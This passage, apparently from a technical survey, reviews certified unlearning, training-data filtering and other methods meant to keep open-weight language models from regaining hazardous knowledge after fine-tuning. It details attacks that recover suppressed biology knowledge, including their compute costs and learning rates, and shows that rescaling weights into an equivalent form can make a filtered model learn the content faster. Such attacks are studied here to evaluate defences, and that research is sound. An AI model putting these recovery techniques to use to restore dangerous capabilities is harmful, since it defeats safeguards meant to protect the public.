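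The experiments used features from two large pretrained networks, ResNeXt-101 for image classification and the language model RoBERTa for movie reviews. On images, supporting more than 10,000 removals at $\varepsilon=1$ lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, and each removal took over 250 times less computation than retraining. But the guarantee covers only data used to train the linear layer on top, so anything RoBERTa learned during its own training remains.

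Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Provable unlearning in topic modeling and downstream tasks*, prove a guarantee that covers an entire topic model, which is a very simple language model, and its adaptation to a new task. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities, ignoring word order. Their method subtracts the forgotten documents from the word counts, updates the topics with a Newton step and adds noise. They then fit a linear classifier on the unlearned topics, and the guarantee still holds by the post-processing rule.

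They also calculate how many documents a developer can remove before the model suffers. With $m$ documents, $n$ words in the vocabulary and $r$ topics, the number grows as

$$\frac{m}{r^2\sqrt{nr}}.$$

With a million documents, 10,000 distinct words and 10 topics, the limit is about 32 removals, leaving out constants and logarithms. The limit is higher if the developer releases only the product of the topic matrix and the classifier, so that users cannot see either one alone. It rises to about 95 if the rarest topic that the task needs makes up 30% of the text. The higher limit doesn't apply if the developer releases all the weights. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that topic models miss important features of modern language models, such as generating text one token at a time.

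### The noise that deep networks need

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so removing a few examples could lead training to a very different solution. A proof has to bound this difference without relying on convexity, and methods do this in different ways.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, keep the Newton step but require the weights to stay within a distance $R$ of zero during training. They prove that the result of the step lies within

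$$\frac{2R(MR+\lambda)}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}}$$

of the retrained weights. Here $M$ limits how fast the curvature changes, $\lambda$ is a constant added to stabilize the step, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the lowest curvature of the loss in any direction. In a deep network, the loss usually curves downward in some directions, which makes $\lambda_{\min}$ negative and the bound larger than $2R$. But any two models within distance $R$ of zero are at most $2R$ apart. This worst-case bound therefore requires more noise than simply adding noise to the original model without a Newton step.

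*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* drops the assumptions about the loss and uses noisy fine-tuning instead. It first shrinks the weights to a length of at most $R$. It then takes $T$ steps on the retain set, each with a gradient clipped to length $c$, a learning rate $\eta$ and fresh noise in every weight. Without weight decay, the theorem sets the variance of the noise per step to

$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(R+c\eta T)^2.$$

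More steps can lower the noise in each step, but the noise also adds up. After $T$ steps, its standard deviation in each weight is

$$\sigma\sqrt T=\frac{3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\,(R+c\eta T),$$

which is $10.2\,(R+c\eta T)$ for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The term in brackets is the greatest possible length of the starting weights and all the gradient steps combined. The typical noise in a single weight is thus ten times larger than everything the model has kept or learned, across all its weights. In practice the paper uses a more precise formula, so the exact factor may be lower.

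The version with weight decay reaches a similar result, but its theorem requires each step to shrink the weights by more than half. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of their original values remains. The developer can then fine-tune on the retain set without noise. This preserves the guarantee because it is post-processing, but it has to rebuild most of the model.

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) found that noisy fine-tuning lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, from 88% to below 20%, where random guessing scores 10%. A further 300 steps of fine-tuning did not restore it. They also proved a minimum noise level per step, but it applies only to this way of proving the guarantee, so a better proof might require less noise.

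Their own method reduces the collapse by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. It also replaces the worst-case distance $R$ with the likely distance between the original and retrained models. Because they estimate that distance in practice, the certificate depends on the estimate being right.

Less noise preserves accuracy but also leaves more evidence of the forgotten data. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) tests a noisy method on ResNet-18, another image classifier. The method classified 90.7% of new images correctly, compared with 93.3% for a retrained model. An attack that tries to recognize training images failed on 22.5% of the forgotten images with the retrained model but on only 3.7% with the noisy method. A certificate covering such a gap would need a fairly large $\varepsilon$. Researchers can also estimate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ by experiment,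 as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) does.

### Rewinding the training run

Mu and Klabjan's method, rewind-to-delete, returns to a checkpoint saved $K$ steps before the end of the original training. It repeats those $K$ steps on the retain set alone and then adds noise. Training with and without the forget set starts from the same weights, so an early checkpoint is still close to the one that retraining would have reached. The gap can widen again while the method repeats the remaining steps. If the forget set is a small part of the data, the noise they require is proportional to about

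$$(1+\eta L)^T-(1+\eta L)^K,$$

where $T$ is the total number of training steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes.

The noise reduction from repeating training steps depends on $\eta L$. For 1,000 steps and $\eta L=0.01$, repeating half the steps reduces the noise by less than 1%, and repeating 99% of them still leaves about a tenth of the original noise. With $\eta L=0.001$, repeating half the steps reduces the noise by 38%, but this still takes a large share of the original training compute.

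The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset and a limit on every example's gradient. It does not cover Adam on small batches, which is how developers usually train language models. Langevin unlearning, another method for non-convex losses, adds noise at every step of the original training, so developers can't apply it to a model they trained without that noise.

### Why one method for every training algorithm amounts to retraining

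Gunn's paper also explains why noisy fine-tuning ends up so close to retraining. Suppose an unlearning method $U$ is applied after training and has a certificate that holds for every training algorithm. Let $S$ be the training data, $D$ the forget set, and $x_*$ an example outside $S$. The proof uses a training algorithm $B$ that returns a model with every weight set to zero if its data include $x_*$, and trains normally otherwise.

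1. Train with $B$ on $S$ and use $U$ to remove $D$. Since $x_*$ is absent, $U$ starts from a normally trained model.
2. Train with $B$ on $S$ plus $x_*$, then use $U$ to remove both $D$ and $x_*$. This time, $U$ starts from all zeros.
3. Both cases leave the same data, $S$ without $D$, so the certificate requires both results to resemble the same reference.
4. The two results must therefore resemble each other.

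$U$ must then produce nearly the same distribution of models whether it starts from the trained model or from zeros. If it produces good models quickly, running it from zeros is an equally quick way to train a good model from scratch. So it cannot produce good models faster than the best method of retraining.

Dolgova and Stich reach a similar conclusion for noisy fine-tuning and bound the difference. If the method has probability $p$ of missing a chosen accuracy when it starts from the trained model, it has probability at most $e^\varepsilon p+2\delta$ of missing it when it starts from random weights. For $p=1\%$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this bound is 2.7%, so the original training would hardly have helped.

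Neither result rules out a certificate that depends on how the developer trained the model. The guarantee of Guo and colleagues depends on a random term in the original loss, and rewind-to-delete also depends on the original training. The developer of an open-weight language model therefore has to prepare for unlearning or at least keep checkpoints. Someone who later downloads the weights cannot add a universal certificate that takes little compute.

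### Differential privacy during training

A developer can also prepare by training the original model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example so that adding or removing any one of them leaves the trained model $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable. The usual method clips each example's gradient and adds noise throughout training. As Guo and colleagues note, the developer then doesn't need to do anything to unlearn an example, because the model already resembles one trained without it. The proof does not require a convex loss.

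The loss of accuracy can be severe. Guo and colleagues trained a small network to recognize house numbers and required it to support ten removals at a total $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1. When they trained the whole network with differential privacy, its accuracy was only 22.7%. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when they trained only the features that way and used their own removal method for the final layer.

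DP2Unlearning, a 2025 method, applies the idea to language models. It trains a model with differential privacy and, after a deletion request, fine-tunes it on the retained data, using roughly half the compute of retraining from scratch. Because this fine-tuning doesn't use the forget set, it preserves the guarantee.

A larger obstacle for hazardous knowledge is that the guarantee weakens with every example the developer wants to remove. For a group of $k$ examples, the standard calculation multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$, and $\delta$ grows even faster. For example, Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in 2025, with $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the bound on $\varepsilon$ for $k$ sequences is $2k$.

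If a secret appears in only one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would produce it with probability $10^{-6}$ after fine-tuning, the bound for VaultGemma is about $7.4\times10^{-6}$. For a secret in five sequences, with the same probability for a model trained without them, $\varepsilon$ is 10 and the bound is about 2.2%. With seven sequences, the bound exceeds 100%. Differential privacy can therefore protect a phone number that appears once, but it gives no useful bound for knowledge of how to grow a pathogen, which is likely to appear in thousands of sequences.

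### Altered inputs

Hsu and colleagues argue that certificates don't rule out differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one on slightly altered inputs. They looked for altered versions of forgotten images that the unlearned model still classified correctly but the retrained model did not. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed this residual knowledge under barely visible changes. Most of the methods they compared had no certificate, so the experiment is stronger evidence about ordinary tests of unlearning than about certificates. A model can match the retrained model on the original images and still differ from it on nearly identical ones.

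They also present a proof that such disagreements are inevitable even for certified models, with a probability of at least about $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this bound is only about 3 in 100,000. It cannot be a minimum for every certified method, because exact retraining satisfies the definition for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and its results have the same distribution as the reference. The proof also assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, which is a lot for models meant to be nearly indistinguishable.

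Two particular models can give different outputs without violating the certificate. Even two models retrained with different random seeds will differ on some inputs. The strict bound only requires that no prompt in $X$ pushes the released model above $\tau$. $X$ can include every altered version of a prompt, in which case the limit of $e^\varepsilon\beta_0+\delta$ applies to all of them.

### The largest models with a guarantee

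Most of these theorems place no limit on model size, but their assumptions and the noise limit it in practice. The noisy fine-tuning experiments on complete networks use small image classifiers such as ViT-Tiny, which has about five million parameters. Guo and colleagues' guarantee extends to much larger networks, but only for examples used to train the final layer. Differential privacy covers a complete language model with a billion parameters, but only for content confined to a few short passages.

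## Models built without the content from the start

A developer who has not yet trained the model can remove the content from the training data and release the reference model itself. If the filter makes no mistakes, this model satisfies the relative bound with $\Delta=0$, but fine-tuning can still teach it the content. Researchers have measured how quickly this happens for filtered models and for several approximations of them. Two methods from late 2026 aim to produce models that are harder to teach the content than a model that never saw it.

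### Filtering dangerous biology from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. To build the filter, they had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from research papers that accompany WMDP-bio. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier can then check the remaining documents and keep those it classifies as harmless.

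The strong filter drops every document that the word list flags, without using the classifier. This removes about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weak filter uses the classifier in the final stage, where it drops only 5%. On a mixed test set, the word list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Some of the papers used to build the word list are also sources for WMDP-bio's questions, so the filter suits WMDP-bio particularly well and may miss other hazards.

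A model can score 46% on the ordinary version of WMDP-bio by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a completion test, in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. Guessing scores 25% on both the remaining questions and the completion test.

| Model at release | Multiple choice | Completion | Average on general tests |
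|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models do no better than guessing on the completion test, but on multiple choice they keep about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Extra practice on harmless multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same two points, so unfamiliarity with the question format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

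### Ten thousand steps of hazardous text

The attack fine-tuned each model on the WMDP-bio papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two trained a small set of added parameters. The longest earlier attack of this kind that O'Brien and colleagues found ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. They plot the recovered accuracy as curves and do not name a level that counts as failure, so the result does not correspond to a particular threshold $\tau$.

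All four runs also used the same learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, a filtered model scored above 60% on WMDP-bio after 126 steps at $3\times10^{-5}$. That is hard to reconcile with 10,000 steps of resistance, although the tests also differed in other ways. The next section covers an October 2026 retest of the Deep Ignorance models.

The attack needed little computing power. A run took 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That figure may overstate the difficulty, because the attack used published papers that anyone can collect, though truly dangerous instructions would be harder to find.

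Filtering did best against fine-tuning on harmless data. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with Wikipedia text, the filtered models' biology scores did not change, whereas circuit breaking quickly failed. A filtered model has little suppressed knowledge for such data to bring back. The absolute bound covers this kind of fine-tuning.

Filtering the training data cannot stop attacks that put the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against these attacks, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the relevant passage.

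### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering requires the developer to sort the whole training set, so Lee and colleagues looked for a method that needs only the few labelled examples used in ordinary unlearning. In the Korean experiment described earlier, the model that relearned quickly had known Korean before it learned to imitate the reference. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference, so the difference in speed must come from the starting weights.

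In practice there is no reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues first unlearned the content with a standard method and then distilled the result into a randomly initialized model. They attacked the models for 500 steps at several learning rates and judged each by its fastest recovery. Distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they tried, and some distilled models relearned nearly as slowly as the reference model.

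How well distillation protects against retraining depends on how well the teacher was unlearned first. In an arithmetic experiment that removed multiplication and division, protection was weakest when the teacher had been unlearned with RMU. That teacher had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. A teacher unlearned by training for maximum entropy had 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

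A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference's resistance in models of 100 million parameters.

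The evidence for larger models is weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

A developer can also train on all the data but steer the hazardous knowledge into chosen parameters and delete those before release. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved parts. The model processed a sample of other text with those parts switched off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining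 text updated all the parameters.

They then deleted the reserved parts and fine-tuned on an equal mix of biology and other text, until the model predicted biology as well as one trained on everything. This took 92 million biology tokens, the same as for a strictly filtered model. A weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the attacker had to supply about two-thirds as much biology text as was used in the original training.

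The main advantage of this method over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, a small model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved parts were deleted, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. Once the reserved parts had begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated them too.

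*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once and to models of up to five billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, gives each subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, its own small module in every layer. Models without a subject's module resisted fine-tuning on that subject about as well as filtered models did. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, less than 1% of the number needed for recovery in the Wikipedia experiment, and Roland and colleagues expect larger attacks to recover part of the ability.

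Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made millions of separate sources removable. Each layer of their one-billion-parameter models, called NULLs, has shared neurons and a pool of other neurons called sinks. The Wikipedia version uses 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article's title determines a random set of 100 sinks that are active on its text. The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from every article, so details found in only one article are stored in its sinks first, which leaves little training signal for the shared neurons to learn them.

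Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts found only in that article and kept facts that other articles also contained. In a second model, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the sinks for the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned the model on part of the text. Its loss on the rest of the text fell about as fast as that of a model trained without the books, whereas fine-tuning reversed unlearning done with NPO within 10 steps.

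In an open-weight model, the developer would have to set the sinks' weights to zero, because users can turn sinks back on if they are only switched off. The paper proposes this but does not test it. Because each sink serves one article in 80, deleting the sinks of 80 random articles would erase about 63% of the pool, along with much of what the model learned from other articles. The method also keeps any fact that appears in several sources. This suits a takedown request for one article, but a developer who wanted to remove knowledge of a pathogen would have to group all the relevant documents into one source before training.

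*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that has already been trained. It adds new modules, moves hazardous knowledge into them and removes them before release. A light round of RMU then suppresses any hazardous knowledge left in the original weights. Fine-tuning could probably undo this step as easily as it undoes RMU elsewhere.

### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

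A filtered model can still learn the missing subject at the normal speed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to slow this learning by adding false biology to the training data, but that often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with gradient ascent in *DETER*. They removed medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, from a collection of educational web pages. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the most medical of the removed documents less likely.

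They then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of medical research, and counted the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text. The attacker used whichever learning rate worked fastest. The table gives the counts in millions. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
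|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting, though, and used weaker suppression at the largest size. The protection is small in absolute terms because 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every model reached the unfiltered model's loss.

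Filtering looks far weaker here than in the Wikipedia experiment, where recovery took at least 85 million tokens. The choice of target probably explains much of the gap. An unfiltered model trained on web pages was trained on few texts in the style of PubMed, so an attacker who trains on PubMed can match that model's loss partly by learning the style. In the Wikipedia experiment, the attacker had to match a model trained on the same kind of articles as the test. Style doesn't fully explain DETER's advantage, though, because its two largest models also did worse than filtered ones on medical questions until the end of the attack.

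In one comparison, the starting probability was again a poor guide to how much retraining recovery took. Optimizers maintain running averages of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages in the smallest model, the loss on medical text was 11.0 higher per token than in an unfiltered model. With separate averages, it was only 0.5 higher. These increases mean that the probability of a typical token fell by factors of about 59,000 and 1.6, respectively. Yet recovery took almost the same number of tokens in both cases, about 1.6 times as many as after filtering.

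### Sealing a model against what it has not learned

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop a finished model from learning a forbidden subject, including facts it has never seen. Their definition of success is close to the strict bound, requiring that no attack in a stated class can raise expected performance on the forbidden subject above $\epsilon_f$ while keeping ordinary performance above $\epsilon_u$. The condition on ordinary performance excludes attacks that ruin the model for other uses, but a ruined model that prints the forbidden content would still violate the strict bound.

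They prove a limit only for a single small step of gradient descent. If $S$ is a smooth score for the forbidden ability, one step with learning rate $\eta$ raises it by at most

$$\Delta S\le\eta\,L\,\|\Pi g_a\|+O(\eta^2),$$

where $g_a$ is the attacker's gradient, $\Pi$ keeps only the directions that affect the score, and $L$ limits how fast the score can change. This resembles the limit $g$ on the rise in log-probability per step, but it applies only at the released weights.

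Li and colleagues' method tries to shrink the attacker's gradient. Many neurons in a language model have a gate whose output is nearly flat when its input is very negative, so almost no gradient passes through. The method briefly fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden material and records which gates open further. It then returns to the original weights and lowers the inputs to those gates, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary ones.

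In one model, this reduced the average slope of the chosen gates on forbidden text by only about 24%. If the gradient through every chosen gate shrank by that amount, an attacker could offset the effect by raising the learning rate by about a third.

The main tests used TOFU's invented authors, and the defender and the attacker had different facts. Each model was scored on how readily it completed the forbidden answers, and the figures here are the highest scores among attacked models that kept 90% of their usefulness. Sealing lowered this score from 50.1% to 27.9% for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 30.5% for the best competing method. The score barely changed for Qwen3.5 9B, from 98.5% to 98.4%. It rose from 53.7% to 86.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because more of the attacked models stayed useful enough to be counted.

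After 125 attack steps, Zephyr 7B scored 34.1% on hazardous biology with sealing and 65.4% without a defence. Plain RMU held the score nearly as low, at 34.8%, although other attacks undo it quickly. This attack used a single low learning rate, $4\times10^{-6}$, so it was probably too weak to distinguish the methods. Li and colleagues also caution that a lower score during an attack does not prove slower learning, because the sealed model starts lower.

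### Costs and untested attacks

| Method | Largest model | Cost in compute | Cost in retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Under 1% of training, but requires a new training run | MMLU down 1.7 points (strong) or 0.1 (weak) |
| UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | 60–80% of retraining at full strength | MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma 2 2B |
| Reserved parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 5–6% more training for the same general ability | Slightly higher loss if compute stays the same |
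| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | One training run instead of five for five versions | Close to filtering on general text |
| NULLs (Ghosal and colleagues) | 1 billion | One extra multiplication per neuron, but requires a new training run | None measurable on four general tests |
| DETER (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | About 2% more training steps | Little change in general loss; biology answers less likely |
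| Sealing (Li and colleagues) | 9 billion | A short round of fine-tuning | Up to 5% of usefulness |

Most of these methods have to start before or during pretraining, so they cannot protect a model that is already public. UNDO and sealing work on a finished model, but UNDO at full strength takes most of the compute of a new training run, and sealing has the least consistent results.

The experiments show that several methods make the content harder to recover under the attacks the researchers tried. They do not prove an upper bound on generation probability. O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case.

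## Why removing information does not limit the speed of recovery

Filtering and unlearning both aim to produce a model with no information about the forbidden content. Even if they succeeded completely, an attacker might need only a few training steps to restore the content. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that has no information about its target and learns it in a single step. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the weights of the Deep Ignorance models without changing any outputs, and much of the filtered model's apparent resistance disappeared.

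### Two meanings of zero information

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B).$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, and $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $B$. If $A$ is a fair coin flip, $H(A)$ is one bit. The mutual information is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are independent, in which case someone who knows $B$ still has only a 50% chance of guessing the flip correctly.

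Rosati and colleagues apply this measure in two ways. The first is between the trained weights $\Theta$ and the harmful dataset $D_H$. If $D_H$ is drawn at random from many possible datasets, $I(D_H;\Theta)$ measures how much the weights reveal about which one was drawn. Complete filtering makes it zero, because the model never trains on the drawn dataset.

Removing information rules out some attacks. The zero-mutual-information version of *PACZero* (2026), a private fine-tuning method, guarantees that guesses about whether a record was in the data are right at most half the time. Zero information can also give an absolute bound, provided that the fine-tuning data do not teach the content. For example, if the weights and the fine-tuning data together contain no information about an invented person's randomly drawn birth year, the fine-tuned model can't name that year more often than chance,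 averaged over the possible years. Deeb and Roger also define removal in terms of information.

But $I(D_H;\Theta)$ only concerns the particular dataset drawn. A model that never saw one collection of virology papers may have learned virology from other papers, or learned enough ordinary biology to pick it up quickly.

The second use of mutual information is between representations and labels. Let $Z$ be the internal representation from which a model makes its prediction, and $Y$ the correct answer. If $I(Y;Z)=0$, no decoder can extract the answer from $Z$, however powerful it is. This is a stronger condition than the failure of one particular test, but it describes only what the model computes at release, and the weights may be very easy to change afterwards.

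### Recovery in one step

Let $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Y=X$ be the answer to recover. The model predicts $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a=0$. Its output is then zero for every input, so the output carries no information about $Y$.

Because $X^2=1$, the attacker's average squared loss is the same for any set of examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

This is the same loss as in the one-weight model used earlier to explain recovery time. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 1 sets $a$ to 1, which makes every prediction correct.

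The weights can be free of information about the harmful data too. Suppose the model has a separate group of weights for useful work, and the developer trains only that group, on safe data. The released weights are then independent of the harmful dataset, as they would be after perfect filtering, and the attack does not change the useful weights. Any certificate that covers this model and is based only on mutual information can guarantee at most one step of retraining before recovery.

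Recovery is so fast because the input already contains the answer and the model lacks only a coefficient. The same can be true of a larger model. Rosati and colleagues consider a layer that computes $W\phi(x)+b$ from fixed features $\phi(x)$. Setting $W$ to zero makes the output constant, which removes all information about the answer. But how fast the output changes with each weight depends only on $\phi(x)$, so the layer responds to further training exactly as it did before.

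None of this conflicts with the guarantees of certified unlearning, because here the retrained reference itself recovers in one step.

### Equivalent weights and the fastest version

A fine-tuning class could slow this recovery by forbidding learning rates as high as 1, but the cap does not help much if the attacker can first rewrite the model in an equivalent form.

Suppose the model has two weights instead of one and predicts $abX$. Dividing $a$ by 10 and multiplying $b$ by 10 leaves the product unchanged, so $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,10)$ give the same function. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first takes about 150 steps to reduce its loss to 0.005, while the second reaches zero loss in one step. A third model, $(0,0)$, also outputs zero for every input, but both of its gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes its weights. An attacker could still make this model trainable by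 changing $b$ by hand.

All three models contain zero information about $Y$, and a developer who trained the model to output zero could end up with any of them. As in the two-model sigmoid example, we can't predict from their outputs at release how fast they will learn.

Large language models also contain weights that affect the output only in combination, so they have many equivalent versions. Switching between such versions is reversible and therefore cannot add or remove information. A certificate $B$ based on information alone must give all of them the same number, and that number has to be true of the fastest:

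$$B\le\inf_{g}T_\epsilon(g\theta;A),$$

where $g\theta$ runs over the equivalent versions of the released weights and $T_\epsilon$ is the recovery time under attack $A$. The certificate could still be useful if every version were slow, but the one-step example shows that zero information does not ensure this.

Under plain gradient descent, training a rescaled model is the same as training the original with a different learning rate for each group of weights. Dividing a group by 10 multiplies its effective learning rate by 100. This equivalence holds throughout training, but Rosati and colleagues note that other optimizers need their own analysis. Rescaling makes no difference if the attacker trains only weights that were not rescaled.

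Researchers tested this idea on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They added a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, trained the classifier, and then set one of its layers to zero so that its output no longer depended on the article. They made 14 versions with identical outputs by scaling down another layer by different amounts. At full scale, the median run reached 70% accuracy after one step of retraining. At one-fiftieth of that scale it took 306 steps, and at still smaller scales none of the five runs reached 70% within 500 steps.

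An attacker can cancel the slowdown at one-fiftieth scale by raising the learning rate 2,500-fold. The result at full scale is less surprising given that the add-on's other layers had already learned to sort the topics and kept what they had learned, even though the representation contained no information about the topics.

A developer might instead base the certificate on some property of the weights or gradients that does change between equivalent versions, but such a measurement can itself be misleading. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) found that a quality score computed from weights alone changed when the weights were rewritten in ways that preserved the model's function, both in small networks and in GPT-type models. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proposes checking whether conclusions drawn from gradients survive such rewriting. A favourable score at release is not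 enough for a safety guarantee if an attacker can move to an equivalent version with a worse score.

### The order of the training data

Even if the developer removes nothing, recovery time can vary for the same amount of information. Rosati and colleagues prove this for a model with a single weight $\theta$, which starts at zero. The model trains once on a harmful example with label $Y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and on many safe examples with label 0. The harmful example moves the weight to $\eta Y$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and each later safe example multiplies it by $1-\eta$.

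The weight shrinks but keeps its sign, and the sign determines $Y$ exactly. The weights therefore contain one full bit about the harmful example wherever it came in the training order, but the loss at the start of an attack is higher if the example came early.

The effect is modest in this model. With 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.1 for both training and the attack, reducing the loss to 0.005 takes 21 steps if the harmful example came last and 22 if it came first. With a training rate of 0.5 and an attack rate of 0.01, it takes 161 and 230 steps. The argument also assumes that the attacker can read the weight with perfect precision. When both rates are 0.1 and the harmful example came first, the weight ends up at about 0.000003, and rounding could easily erase its sign.

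Experiments on Pythia-160M also support this. They placed a fixed block of training on the target task at different positions among thousands of steps of ordinary training. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. For news topics, recovery time dropped sharply as the block neared the end of training, while for a text-generation task the drop was smaller. The experiments did not measure mutual information in these models, so only the proof shows that it can stay constant.

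Further evidence comes from larger models trained with DETER, which suppresses a subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi compared early and late suppression, with the same number of suppression steps and similar general loss. At 224 million parameters, a model trained with suppression from the start needed 4.1 times as many medical tokens to recover as a model trained on filtered data. Starting suppression after 60% of pretraining raised this to 6.8 times.

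These models had also been trained on medical documents that the filtered model was never trained on, though only to make those documents less likely. Their weights presumably depend on the documents, yet they recovered more slowly than the filtered model, so a model that depends less on the data does not necessarily recover more slowly.

### A scrubbed BERT model

Rosati and colleagues also tested an unlearned model, a very small version of the language model BERT trained to recognize news topics. They removed its knowledge of two topics by pushing its representations of articles on those topics toward its representations of other articles. Its accuracy at telling the two topics apart fell to 53%, close to guessing, while its accuracy on the retained topics was 96%.

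A simple decoder extracted 0.115 nats of information about the scrubbed topics from the scrubbed model's last layer, down from 0.457 before the scrub. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The same decoder extracted slightly more, 0.140 nats, from a model with random weights. Yet the scrubbed model recovered in 252 steps on average, while the random model had not recovered after 1,000. A stronger decoder might have found more information in the scrubbed model, so these results don't show that the scrub removed everything.

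The drop from 280 recovery steps to 25 came from rewriting one of these scrubbed models in an equivalent form. The rewriting did not change the outputs or the measured representations, so information in them cannot explain the drop.

This comparison used a single random seed. For each version, it used the fastest of three learning rates, which was the highest rate in both cases. An even higher rate might have helped the original version more, in which case the tenfold difference would overstate the benefit of rewriting.

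### The Deep Ignorance models tested again

In the most important experiment, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned two of the Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter, as released. They also fine-tuned the filtered model in an equivalent form that trains faster, and the unfiltered model in an equivalent form that trains more slowly.

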